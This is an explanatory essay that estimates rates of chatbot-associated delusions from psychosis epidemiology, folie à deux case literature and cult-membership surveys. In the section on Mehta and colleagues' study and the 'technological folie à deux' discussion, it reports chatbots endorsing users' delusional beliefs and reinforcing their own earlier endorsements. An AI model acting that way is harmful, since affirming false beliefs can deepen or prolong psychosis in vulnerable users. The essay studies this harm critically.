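Clinicians who try to prevent psychosis look for a narrower group. A person is in the *clinical high-risk state* if a trained interviewer finds mild psychotic symptoms, brief psychotic episodes that end on their own, or a genetic risk combined with declining ability to cope with daily life. Some researchers also include subtle disturbances of thinking and perception. *Prevalence of Individuals at Clinical High-Risk of Psychosis in the General Population* (Salazar de Pablo, Woods and colleagues, 2021) pooled 13 general-population samples, mostly of adolescents and young adults, and found that 1.7% met the criteria (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 2.9%), compared with 19.2% in clinical samples.

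Many people in this state never become psychotic. *Transition to psychosis in randomized clinical trials* reports that 13.8% of people in observational cohorts had become psychotic after one year and 17.4% after two. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Comprehensive review of multidimensional biomarkers in the ShangHai At Risk for Psychosis*, put the two-year rate at 29.1%, so anyone using a transition rate should check its date. Raballo, Poletti and Preti (2026), in *Familial high-risk (FHR) for severe mental illness in clinical high-risk for psychosis*, found an overall rate of 18.7% across 93 studies with follow-ups of different lengths. The rate was about 37% in studies with four years of follow-up, but one of their two models gave a confidence interval of 2% to 94% for that rate.

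Multiplying the prevalence of the high-risk state by its transition rate overestimates the number of new cases. If 1.7% of young people are at high risk and 13.8% of those become psychotic within a year, there should be about 235 new cases per 100,000. The European and Brazilian study found 44 per 100,000 at ages 18 to 24. Even if the study missed half the cases, the prediction would be more than twice the actual rate. The likely reason is that the transition rates come mostly from people who had sought help or been referred to a specialist, while the 1.7% includes people who had not. Even if all 44 cases came from the high-risk 1.7%, only 2.6% of that group would have become psychotic in the year.

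### Why the figures differ so widely

These rates range from a few hundredths of a percent to several percent, mainly because researchers counted different things. Psychiatrists often describe psychosis as a continuum, with occasional mild experiences at one end and lasting disorders at the other. Each rate depends on where researchers set the cutoff and whether they ask about one year or a lifetime. The last column of the table applies each rate to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

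| What researchers counted | Source | Rate | People per 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic disorder, in one year | Jongsma and colleagues | 0.027% | 320,000 |
| Delusional disorder, lifetime | Perälä and colleagues | 0.18% | 2.2 million |
| Bipolar I disorder, lifetime | Perälä and colleagues | 0.24% | 2.9 million |
| Delusional experience, lifetime | McGrath and colleagues | 1.3% | 16 million |
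| Clinical high-risk state, when interviewed | Salazar de Pablo and colleagues | 1.7% | 20 million |
| Any psychotic experience, past year | McGrath and colleagues | 2.0% | 24 million |
| Any psychotic disorder, lifetime | Perälä and colleagues | 3.06% | 37 million |
| Any psychotic experience, lifetime | McGrath and colleagues | 5.8% | 70 million |

The studies in the table used different methods, so the rows do not form a series of ever larger groups. If every psychotic disorder begins with milder symptoms, delusional experiences should be more common than disorders, yet the share of Finns who had had a psychotic disorder was larger than the share of respondents in the 18 countries who had had a delusional experience. But McGrath and colleagues had excluded people with known psychosis, and lay interviewers asking a few questions find fewer cases than psychiatrists with access to hospital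 records.

Changing the definition alone can produce most of this spread within one group of people. For *Prevalence and Predictors of Interview-Assessed Clinical High-Risk Symptoms in the General Population* (Schultze-Lutter and Michel, 2018), psychologists interviewed 2,683 people aged 16 to 40 by telephone. Of these, 21.1% had ever had a symptom used to identify high risk of psychosis, 13.8% currently had one, and 2.4% met the full criteria for high risk.

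Questionnaires can produce even higher figures. In *Psychotic‐like experiences and associated factors in resident physicians*, a Canadian survey, 56.7% of the doctors agreed with at least one psychotic-like statement about the previous three months, but only 1.3% reached the screening cut-off for a psychotic disorder. The statement they agreed with most often was that some people are not what they seem to be, while 3.0% had felt that electrical devices such as computers could influence the way they think. Someone who had read about persuasive chatbots might reasonably agree with the statement about devices, so old questionnaires may now produce more false positives than they used to.

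The same problem affects Buck and Maheux's classification of 28% of young Americans as at elevated risk. That share, based on a questionnaire cut-off, is about sixteen times what interviewers find in the general population. *Psychotic experiences in the general population, a review* (Staines, Healy and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which clinical interviews confirmed psychotic experiences in only 27% of the people flagged by a different questionnaire.

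### Which of these people are susceptible?

Any of the larger groups could be used to estimate the factor *s*, the share of exposed people who are susceptible, but each choice assumes something about how chatbots do harm. Using the 3% who have ever had a psychotic disorder assumes that chatbots mainly bring back or worsen an existing illness. It would leave out the student who thought he could predict the stock market, who had no psychiatric history. Using the 1.7% at clinical high risk assumes that chatbots mostly push people already close to psychosis into it, and that a rate measured in teenagers and young adults also holds for 50-year-olds. Using the 5.8% with any psychotic experience would include more people, but it treats a voice heard once, years ago, as a lasting vulnerability.

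Most people with psychotic experiences never become ill, which is a serious objection to this last choice. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues put their risk of psychosis at only 0.5% to 1% a year, so calling all 70 million of them "at risk from ChatGPT" would be alarming and probably wrong. But these people developed psychosis at that rate without chatbots. The rate therefore helps estimate *p*₀, the probability of falling ill anyway, but doesn't settle how many people are susceptible. Nobody has measured how many of the same people would fall ill after eight weeks of nightly conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them.

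Counting only people with psychotic experiences would also miss most future patients. Staines and colleagues report that about 8% of adolescents have such experiences and that these adolescents are about four times as likely as others to develop a psychotic disorder. At those rates, about three quarters of later cases would come from adolescents who had reported no psychotic experiences. If chatbots multiplied everyone's risk by the same factor, most of the extra cases would come from that group too.

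The annual incidence of 0.027% is the only figure in the table that should never be used for *s*. It is the share of people who fell ill in a year, so it already includes the probability of falling ill. Multiplying it by another such probability would count that step twice.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

If chatbots had no effect on psychosis, many of their users would still become psychotic. In autumn 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. At a rate of 27 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, they would have about 216,000 first episodes a year, or about 4,150 a week. For the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in December 2026, the figures would be 324,000 a year, or about 6,200 a week.

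The confidence interval for Jongsma and colleagues' pooled rate would put the yearly total of first episodes between 264,000 and 380,000. If all users had the rate found in Santiago, the total would be about 76,000, and at the American rate it would be more than a million.

All of these people would be chatbot users when they fell ill, because the calculation includes only users. Some would tell the chatbot about their new beliefs, and some would receive encouraging replies. If a family member found such a conversation and took it to a journalist in one case in a hundred, journalists would hear of about 60 new cases a week.

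Restricting the count to the heaviest users does not remove the problem. The earlier illustration counted people who have long sessions and see the chatbot as a therapist, and it gave 33 million people per billion, or about 40 million of ChatGPT's current users. At the ordinary rate, these users would have about 10,800 first episodes a year, or just over 200 a week. The true number is probably higher, because people at elevated risk seem to use chatbots more.

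A collection of striking stories therefore cannot show that chatbots cause psychosis. But the calculation does not rule out harm, because press reports would look much the same if chatbots raised the rate slightly.

The definition of an AI-associated delusion used here includes existing delusions that get worse, so the background includes users who already have a psychotic disorder as well as first episodes. If the Finnish lifetime rate applied to all 1.2 billion users, about 37 million would have had such a disorder at some time, though many will have recovered. The Shanghai review gives a prevalence of 4.62 per 1,000 for China, over an unspecified period. At that rate, about 5.5 million users would be affected. If one in ten of them relapsed in a given year, there would be 550,000 relapses, well above the number of first episodes.

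### What could make the background rate wrong

Jongsma and colleagues drew 79% of their studies from Europe and only 8% from North America. Their pooled rates for richer and poorer countries were similar, but few of the studies came from poorer countries. The pooled rate also leaves out people under 18 and over 64, some of whom use chatbots. Older people still matter for counts of symptoms. In a later analysis of the same international surveys, McGrath projected that nearly a quarter of first psychotic experiences begin after age 40.

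Someone who knows the ages and countries of a chatbot's users can improve the estimate by applying a separate rate to each group. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates the incidence and prevalence of 12 mental disorders, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, across 204 countries and territories. Young users affect the result most. If half the users had the rate found at ages 18 to 24, 44.2 per 100,000, and the rest had the pooled rate, the average would rise from 27 to about 35.

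The link between illness and chatbot use is a harder problem. Early illness may increase use, but severe illness could leave a person unable to hold a conversation, or in a hospital ward without a phone. If people about to have a first episode were twice as likely as others to use chatbots, the expected number of cases among users would roughly double.

Background rates also change over time. *Temporal trends of psychiatric disorders incidence by sex, education and immigration status* followed about five million people in Sweden from 2004 to 2019 and found stable or falling rates for most disorders. *Age-period-cohort analysis of schizophrenia incidence in China and Japan* used data through 2021 and found a sharp rise in risk among Japanese people born after 2000. Many of those people are now at an age when both psychosis and chatbot use are common. A further rise among them could easily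 be mistaken for an effect of chatbots, even though the trend began before ChatGPT existed.

### Cannabis as a comparison

Researchers have faced a similar problem with cannabis. Most people who use it never become psychotic, but frequent use is associated with a higher risk of psychosis. Staines and colleagues cite evidence that people who keep using it are more likely to have recurring psychotic experiences. They also cite a study in which cannabis use and psychotic experiences shared environmental risk factors, so those factors may explain part of the association. Likewise, loneliness or lack of sleep may explain part of any association between heavy chatbot use and delusions.

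The best-known attempt to measure the effect of dose came from the same European network as the six-country incidence study. In 2019 Marta Di Forti and colleagues published a comparison in *The Lancet Psychiatry* of 901 people with a first episode of psychosis and 1,237 people without one from the same areas. They asked participants how often they had used cannabis and what kind, then used the kind to estimate its strength in THC, the main intoxicating ingredient. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the odds of a psychotic disorder were 3.2 times as high for daily users as for people who had never used cannabis, and 4.8 times as high for daily users of strong cannabis. Even if the 4.8 ratio is entirely causal and the ordinary rate is 27 per 100,000, only about 130 per 100,000 daily users of strong cannabis would have a first episode in a given year.

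To find out how many cases in a whole population are due to an exposure, epidemiologists calculate the *population attributable fraction*. This is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = *c* × (*R* − 1) / *R*

Here *c* is the share of cases with the exposure, and *R* is the factor by which the exposure multiplies the risk. For a rare outcome, the odds ratio approximates *R* well. About 29.5% of the patients had used cannabis daily, so with an odds ratio of 3.2 the fraction is 0.295 × 2.2 / 3.2, or about 20%. The formula assumes that cannabis causes the whole difference in risk, so the fraction is too high if some of the difference comes from causes shared by cannabis use and psychosis.

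For strong cannabis, Di Forti and colleagues estimated an attributable fraction of 12% across all their sites, 30% in London and 50% in Amsterdam. The fraction varies so much partly because it depends on how many people in a city use strong cannabis. It would therefore make no sense to apply one of these percentages to chatbots, even if chatbots and cannabis raised an individual's risk by the same amount.

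The method applies to chatbots better than the numbers. It requires new patients from a defined area who are diagnosed by the same criteria, a comparison group from the same area, and a history of each person's exposure before they fell ill. For chatbots, the dose could be hours of personal conversation, and the equivalent of cannabis strength might be the model or how readily it agreed with the user. Saved conversations could record both more accurately than people remember their cannabis use, but they would have to cover the months before the first symptoms.

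### Applying the five checks

Psychosis rates do well on the five checks for estimating how many people would have fallen ill anyway. The people in the older studies had no modern chatbots, as a background rate requires. A company can correct for differences in age and country if it knows those details about its users, and a yearly rate converts easily to a weekly number of new cases. Outcome and ascertainment need more care. The pooled incidence can be compared with a count of newly diagnosed patients, but not with the number of people an automated classifier flags in a week, since many of them may have been ill for years or have no disorder.

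The same rates are a poor measure of how many people are susceptible, again mainly because of exposure. Nobody in the older studies had spent weeks confiding in a chatbot that supported a false belief, so the results cannot show who would have become deluded if they had. The larger figures do not set an upper limit either, because even the 5.8% with psychotic experiences leaves out people with no psychiatric history, such as the student.

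## What the literature on folie à deux can supply

More than a century before chatbots existed, psychiatrists described people who took on a companion's delusion. They call the condition *folie à deux*, French for "madness of two". One person, the *primary*, already has a delusion, usually because of an illness such as schizophrenia. A close and often isolated companion, the *secondary*, comes to share it. Secondaries had spent months or years talking to someone who supported a false belief, which is the exposure missing from the psychosis surveys.

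*Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes a mother in her seventies and a daughter in her fifties who withdrew socially after the father died. Both came to believe that the people around them wanted to harm them. They lived in near-total seclusion for ten years, until an electrician saw the state of their flat and called an ambulance. The daughter was severely malnourished, partly because she had been giving her food to her mother. Doctors put the women in separate wards and gave both antipsychotics. The mother, whom they judged to be the primary case, lost her delusions within weeks, but the daughter only partly recovered.

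### How the diagnosis came and went

Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret coined the term "folie à deux" in 1877. *Folie a Deux*, a case report from a medical ward, summarises their criteria: a more active and intelligent person imposes a delusion on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion is somewhat plausible.

In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and divided them into four types, which are described in StatPearls, a medical reference work. In *imposed* psychosis, a healthy person takes on the delusion and soon loses it after separation. In *communicated* psychosis, the second person resists the delusion for a long time, then keeps it even after separation. *Simultaneous* psychosis develops in both people at once, and in *induced* psychosis someone who is already psychotic adopts another patient's delusions. So even in 1942, recovery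 after separation was expected only in some cases.

The American diagnostic manual, the DSM, listed folie à deux as shared paranoid disorder in its third edition and shared psychotic disorder in its fourth. The fifth edition dropped the separate diagnosis and moved such cases into a residual group of psychotic disorders. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 called the condition induced delusional disorder, but ICD-11 has no separate category and treats these cases as delusional disorder. Researchers therefore can't count recent cases by searching hospital records for a diagnosis code.

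### What the published cases describe

Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, analysed case reports published from 1942 to 1993. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, continued the search to 2005. They found 64 more cases, kept the 42 that met their criteria, and set their results beside the older ones:

| | 1942–1993 (61 pairs) | 1993–2005 (42 pairs) |
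|---|---|---|
| Married or common-law couple | 18 | 22 |
| Parent and child | 19 | 8 |
| Siblings | 18 | 11 |
| Friends | 6 | 1 |
| Pair socially isolated | 53 | 27 |
| Mental illness in the secondary's family | 33 | 12 |

Isolation is the most consistent finding, though the older figure is uncertain. The table implies that 87% of the earlier pairs were isolated, while *Folie à Deux and the Courts* (2010), a review of American legal cases, says only that more than two thirds of the pairs in the same study were. Neither review had a comparison group. To show that isolation raises the risk, researchers would also need to know how many people live in isolation with a deluded relative without ever adopting the delusion.

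In the newer cases, 12 of the 42 secondaries had another diagnosis, including six with schizophrenia, and five had a psychiatric history from before the shared delusion. Arnone and colleagues suggest that contact with the primary may trigger an illness that the secondary would have developed anyway. They point out that primaries and secondaries did not differ significantly in family or personal history, but with 42 pairs and many histories missing, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. In chatbot cases, the same uncertainty applies to *p*₀, the probability that a user would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

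The exposure was also much longer than in many chatbot cases. Arnone and colleagues report that secondaries had been exposed to the primary's psychosis for an average of 73 months, but they give the average length of the relationship as 31 months, so the two figures may have been swapped. Even 31 months is much longer than the eight weeks over which the student who thought he could predict the stock market became ill.

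### Where "1.7% to 2.6% of admissions" comes from

Papers on folie à deux often say that it accounts for 1.7% to 2.6% of psychiatric hospital admissions. *Hallucinations as the Primary Presenting Feature in "Folie à Famille"*, a 2025 case report, repeats the figure, as do Schopfer and Eshmawey, who took it from StatPearls. StatPearls cites a 2003 article by Wehmeier, Barth and Remschmidt, whose title describes it as a review of the concept and an unusual family case. The admissions data probably come from an older study, but neither StatPearls nor Schopfer and Eshmawey name the hospitals, country or years.

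The figure is also hard to reconcile with the number of published cases. A hospital with 1,000 psychiatric admissions a year would see 17 to 26 cases annually. In under four years, it would see as many cases as Arnone and colleagues found in about twelve years of the world's journals. Doctors publish only a small fraction of the cases they see, so this doesn't prove the figure wrong. But the figure could also come from an unusual hospital or a very broad definition.

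Even a sound figure couldn't be used to estimate cases among chatbot users, because it is a percentage of people already admitted to a psychiatric hospital. Applying it to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would therefore be a mistake, though it would give 20 to 31 million people. Converting the percentage into a risk requires the rate of psychiatric admissions and the number of people who live closely with a deluded person. If a region had 500 psychiatric admissions a year per 100,000 residents, and 2% of them were for folie à deux, it would have 10 cases a year per 100,000 residents. If 1,000 of those residents lived closely with a deluded person, their yearly risk would be 1%. If only 200 did, the same 2% of admissions would mean a yearly risk of 5%.

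No one appears to have measured the rate of folie à deux in the population. The Merck Manuals' *Other Schizophrenia Spectrum and Psychotic Disorders* says that the prevalence is unknown, and *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions* (Lew-Starowicz, 2012) says that definite rates are lacking because the literature is mostly case reports. The most useful number would be the share of deluded people's close companions who adopt the delusion. *Folie à deux*, a report on two mother-and-son pairs, observes that many people with schizophrenia live with relatives who never adopt their delusions, which suggests that the share is low but doesn't provide a figure.

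Case reports can't fill the gap because they overrepresent severe cases and miss mild ones and people who recover quickly. Doctors write up cases that are unusual or instructive, and *Folie à Deux and the Courts* mentions one in which the companion was a dog. Affected people rarely seek help because they don't think anything is wrong, so many come to notice only after a crisis. A psychiatrist may also treat the primary without learning that anyone else shares the belief.

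### Does the comparison fit chatbots?

Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues made the comparison in a 2026 article in *Nature Mental Health*, "Technological folie à deux". Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, summarise the feedback loop that article proposes, in which a user raises a delusional idea and the chatbot supports it. The user becomes more convinced and returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot supports again. Over many rounds the story grows more elaborate.

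The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He points out that a chatbot may supply most of an introverted user's social contact. Other people would usually object to a strange idea or politely change the subject, but a user with no one else to talk to doesn't get those reactions. Isolation might therefore matter for chatbot users too. To measure it, researchers would need to ask whether anyone else hears about the belief, because hours of chatbot use don't show this.

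Alexander also identifies the main weakness of the analogy: it is unclear whether the user or the chatbot is the primary. He thinks the user most often suggests the idea first and the chatbot returns it slightly strengthened. In the classic account, separation cures the secondary. If the user had the delusion first, the user is the primary, and the classic account gives no reason to expect that taking away the chatbot will cure them.

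The symptoms also match only partly. Alexander expects secondaries to hold the borrowed belief much as people hold ordinary mistakes, and to have fewer hallucinations than other psychotic patients. Hallucinations are uncommon in the reported chatbot cases, which fits that description. The published secondaries fit it less well. Arnone and colleagues found hallucinations in 25 of the 42 newer cases, and the secondary usually had them too, though often less intensely. Perhaps many of these secondaries were ill in their own right.

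### Measuring influence in both directions

Mehta and colleagues tested the feedback loop on real conversations. Nineteen people donated 390,447 messages, most through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled each message that endorsed a delusion, meaning an apparently sincere belief in something impossible or highly implausible. By this measure, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed delusions.

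The researchers then modelled how past messages predict the next one. Each delusional message gives a push that fades as the conversation continues. For a user's next message, the model can be written as:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

The baseline, *α*, is the user's tendency to write a delusional message when no influence from earlier ones remains. The terms *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the accumulated, fading influence of earlier delusional messages from the chatbot and the user, respectively, and each *β* is the strength of that source. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next message. The half-life is the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before a message's influence falls by half.

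| Direction of influence | Strength (*β*) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it exceeded the user's effect on the chatbot after about two turns. The largest average effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, an increase of 1.09 in log-odds, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own previous replies, so one endorsement makes the next more likely. Mehta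 and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's consistency with its earlier messages did more to sustain delusional content than its tendency to agree with the user.

Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model made its predictions of the messages significantly worse (*p* < 0.001). This supports the feedback loop but doesn't prove it, because the method, Granger causality, tests only whether one series of events helps predict another. A user who is becoming manic may send more delusional messages each hour whatever the chatbot replies.

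Labelling errors could also make it look as if the chatbot influenced the user when it didn't. The classifier missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters judged delusional, and about a third of those it flagged were false alarms. If it misses a user's delusional message but flags the chatbot's agreeing reply, that reply will help predict the user's next delusional message even if it had no effect on the user, because it carries information about the missed message. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as error-free.

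The study can't be used to estimate any rate among chatbot users in general, because all 19 participants had experienced delusions and had volunteered for research on chatbot harms. The percentages of delusional messages describe only these participants' conversations.

### A prediction about separation

The idea that secondaries recover after separation could be tested in chatbot users, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. The Merck Manuals says that secondaries usually give up the belief once apart from the primary. StatPearls adds that separation may not be enough or may even make matters worse, and advises doctors to consider another diagnosis if the delusion persists. If doctors follow that advice, some patients who don't recover are no longer counted as cases, which makes separation look more effective than it is. Arnone and colleagues list the treatments that secondaries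 received but give no recovery rate for separation. Only eight of the 42 secondaries were treated by separation alone.

The chatbot cases have the same problem. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient improved after hospital staff barred him from using ChatGPT, but he had also stopped taking drugs, started an antipsychotic and begun to sleep normally. He later stopped the antipsychotic and continued to improve while still limiting his chatbot use. His improvement is consistent with the prediction, but also with recovery from a drug-induced episode.

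A proper test would compare deluded users who stop using chatbots with similar users who continue, while recording medication, sleep and drug use. If chatbots keep delusions going, those who stop should recover sooner. Suppose 60 of 100 people who stop recover within a month, compared with 45 of 100 who continue. Stopping would then account for at most 15 of the 60 recoveries, and possibly fewer if people tend to stop because they are already getting better. For that reason, researchers would ideally assign the advice to stop at random.

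The findings of Mehta and colleagues suggest a second comparison. If a chatbot's earlier messages sustain the delusional content, starting a new conversation without that history should reduce that content, even if the person keeps using the same chatbot. The comparison would require turning off any feature that carries memories between conversations.

Recovery after separation would show that chatbots prolong delusions, but not that they start them. The difference matters for an estimate because the number of people with a delusion at any moment can rise without more people becoming deluded. In the earlier invented example, if chatbots doubled the duration of delusions from two months to four, that number would rise from about 5 to 10 per 100,000.

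## What surveys of cult involvement can supply

The literature on folie à deux doesn't give a population rate, and it covers only people who adopt a delusion. For coercive influence, cult membership is the closest comparison that has survey data. In Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update on Cults* (1996), the psychologist Michael Langone defines cults as groups that often exploit their members, typically by manipulating them into compliance and making them anxiously dependent on the group and its leaders. Some scholars of religion prefer the term "new religious movement" because "cult" has become an insult.

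### How many people say they have joined

Most of the surveys date from the 1980s and early 1990s. The International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA) has summarised them, and the polling company YouGov ran a new one in October 2025.

| Survey | People asked | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and Reimer, 1982 | Adults in San Francisco and Montreal | Taking part in new religious or similar movements, including kung fu groups | About 20%; 2–5% in groups often thought cultic |
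| Bloomgarden and Langone, 1984 | High school students in two Boston suburbs | Being a cult member | 3% and 1.5% |
| Zimbardo and Hartley, 1985 | 1,000 high school students in the San Francisco Bay Area | Being a cult member; contact with a recruiter from a group the student thought was a cult | 3% members; 54% contacted |
| Canteras and colleagues, 1992 | 1,517 people in Spain aged 14 to 29 | Being a cult member | 0.5% |
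| ICR, 1993 | Respondents to a weekly general survey | Ever involved in a cult, or in what others might consider one | About 1% |
| Lottick, 1993 | More than 1,000 Pennsylvania physicians | Own or a family member's involvement in a cult, defined as a harmful group | 2.2% |
| YouGov, 2025 | 2,232 US adult citizens | Ever joined a coercive or cult-like group; contact with one in person | 3% joined; 35% contacted |

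The 3% from the Bay Area is the share of members among the 535 students who had met a recruiter. Among all 1,000 students, 16 (1.6%) said they were current members, and another 15 said they had left a cult.

Canadian surveys vary just as much. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *New Religious Movements* reports that the sociologist Reginald Bibby found only a fraction of 1% of Canadians involved in new religions in 1982. A Quebec survey cited by Chagnon in *Religion and Identity* found that 5.4% of people had at some time taken part in an Eastern-inspired movement.

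### Why the surveys disagree

People disagree about what a cult is. In the Bay Area study, 90% of students called the "Moonies" a cult, but only 64% called the Unification Church one, although "Moonies" is a nickname for its members. Only 38% called CARP, the church's student branch, a cult. Students who said they had joined a cult named groups as different as Hare Krishna and the Ku Klux Klan. In the YouGov poll, 25% of Americans called Taylor Swift fans a cult, and 71% of Democrats but only 13% of Republicans said the same of Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Whether a former MAGA supporter reports having been in a cult may therefore depend on their current politics.

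Lottick reduced this problem by defining a cult as a harmful group, but he asked physicians about their families as well as themselves. If each physician had five close relatives in mind, the 2.2% is the share of six-person families in which at least one person had joined. The rate per person would be about 0.4% if relatives joined independently, and as high as 2.2% if whole families always joined together. The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt YouGov's result. In its poll, 12% of respondents said a family member had joined a cult-like group. If they had ten relatives in mind on average, and those relatives joined independently, about 1.3% of the relatives had joined, which is less than half the 3% of respondents who said they had joined one themselves. Some respondents may not know what their relatives have joined, but some of the 3% may also be wrong about their own involvement.

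Other people are in cults but do not say so. ICSA quotes the psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West, who argued that most current members either do not yet realise that the group is exploiting them or cannot admit it. Someone who lets a chatbot make every decision might likewise say in a survey that it is very helpful. Membership records are no more reliable, since Marcia Rudin points out that groups may inflate their numbers and that several groups may count the same person if that person drifts between them.

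Surveys also count people who grew up in a group rather than joining it. At ICSA's 2014 conference, 21 of the 72 former members who answered a questionnaire had been born or raised in a group. People who attend these conferences are not typical of former members, but if the same proportion held generally, a lifetime rate of 1% would mean about 0.7% of people had joined from outside. No adult has yet grown up with a chatbot, so only the smaller figure is relevant to chatbots.

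### When a few wrong answers triple the rate

Suppose that 1% of people have been in a cult and all of them say so, while 2% of everyone else wrongly answers yes. The survey would then find:

(0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0298

The result is about 3%, and two thirds of the people who said yes would never have been in a cult. The result would also be about 3% if nobody had been in a cult and 3% of people wrongly answered yes.

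Error rates of this size are realistic. Pew Research Center found that about 4% to 7% of respondents in online opt-in polls, which draw on people who sign up to take surveys, were bogus and tended to choose positive answers. In another Pew experiment, reported in 2024, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. These errors are hard to screen out. In Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), matching respondents to voter files, one of three screening methods, made the estimates worse because it removed genuine respondents.

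YouGov's cult poll also used an opt-in panel. Respondents under 30 were about twice as likely as older people to call themselves susceptible to cult recruitment (29% against 14%). Part of that gap may not be real, because bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young, according to Pew Research Center. Religion Watch's *Current Research* (2026) reports that YouGov admitted that fraudulent respondents, mostly people overseas seeking payment, had distorted a British survey that appeared to show young people returning to church. The Bible Society withdrew the report based on that survey. This does not show that the American cult poll has the same fault, but even a small share of bogus answers could distort a result as low as 3%.

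People can also give false answers without meaning to cheat. In January 1979, two months after more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, Albert Gollin asked residents of Washington, DC, what they thought of several religious movements, one of which did not exist. The sociologist Eileen Barker reports in *Religious Movements* (1986) that one in ten said they had heard of it and over a quarter viewed it unfavourably. Presumably fewer people would claim to have joined an invented cult than to have heard of one, so the 10% is not an estimate of false reports of membership.

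### From a lifetime total to a yearly rate

A lifetime total does not show how many people are in cults now or how many join each year. Langone's estimate, published by ICSA, converts one into the other. He assumes that 2.5 million Americans have belonged to a cultic group at some time within a "lifetime" period of 30 years, and that they stayed for six years on average:

members at any one time = 2,500,000 × 6 / 30 = 500,000

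people joining each year = 500,000 / 6 ≈ 83,000

He rounds the second figure to 85,000. If membership is steady, about as many people leave each year as join. The yearly figure is 2.5 million divided by 30, because the six years cancel out. A wrong assumption about length of stay therefore changes the estimated number of current members but not the estimated number who join each year.

The six years are a rough guess based on a study of 308 former members of 101 groups, who had stayed for 6.7 years on average. People who left a group after a week are unlikely to take part in such research. Barker says that the Unification Church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, and that 30,000 or more people may have passed through it during the 1970s. If so, they stayed for at most about 3.3 years on average, and applying that to all groups would reduce Langone's estimate from 500,000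 to 275,000. But the 11 former members interviewed for *Being in-between*, seven of whom had been born into their groups, had spent an average of 16 years in them, which would raise the estimate to 1.3 million.

The method's assumption that people joined at a constant rate over the 30 years is also questionable. Barker saw no evidence by 1986 that the new religions were still growing, so the method could overstate recruitment in later years. The 2.5 million figure is the weakest input because it is only about 1% of the American population in the early 1990s and, as the example above shows, wrong answers could easily produce most of a 1% result. If half of those who said yes had never been in a cult, both of Langone's results would fall by half. Even so, *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* cites a figure of more than 2.5 million for North America as the most recent systematic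 estimate.

If accurate, the figure of 85,000 people a year amounts to about 33 per 100,000 Americans in the mid-1990s. This rate is an average over all Americans, including those who never met a recruiter, so it understates the risk to those who did.

### What happens after a recruiting weekend

Contact with a recruiter is a poor measure of exposure. In the Bay Area study, the most common encounter was a cult member stopping a student on the street to ask for a donation, and only 43% of the contacted students thought the person was actively recruiting. Such an encounter is more like opening a chatbot once than talking to it every night.

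Barker studied a much stronger exposure. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) describes how she followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area in 1979. According to her *In God's Name*, the church controlled almost everything about these weekends. Guests had no contact with the outside world and little chance to talk to one another without a member present, and someone was likely to accompany them even to the bathroom.

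Eileen Barker followed people who attended Unification Church workshops and found that 90% did not join. Most of those who joined left within two years without outside help. The Spectator's 1984 review of her book on the study, The Making of a Moonie, reported that about 4% of the attendees were full-time members two years later. Other accounts put the figure slightly below 4%.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 104 potential recruits at the church's American workshops at around the same time. After the first two days 71% left, and 9% eventually joined. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 9% runs from about 5% to 16%. The rate also depends on when counting starts. About 30 people stayed beyond the second day and nearly a third of them joined, so a study that enrolled people on the third day would have found a conversion rate more than three times as high.

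### Two readings of the same numbers

Barker tested a belief held by many parents and journalists in the 1970s, that cults "brainwashed" recruits with techniques nobody could resist or undo. If the workshop alone determined the outcome, everyone who attended would have joined. Some didn't, and she concluded that the techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, adds that groups with such powerful methods should have grown much larger and kept more of their members. He sees converts as active people who often seek out a group and try it for a while.

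Langone and other critics of cults think that Barker refuted a claim no serious expert had made. They find it remarkable that nearly 4% of the people who attended a weekend workshop were full-time members two years later. By their account, only about 1% of those who attended the evangelist Billy Graham's meetings came forward to commit themselves, and those who did then went home to their families and jobs. They think manipulation can be real even if it works only on some people in some circumstances.

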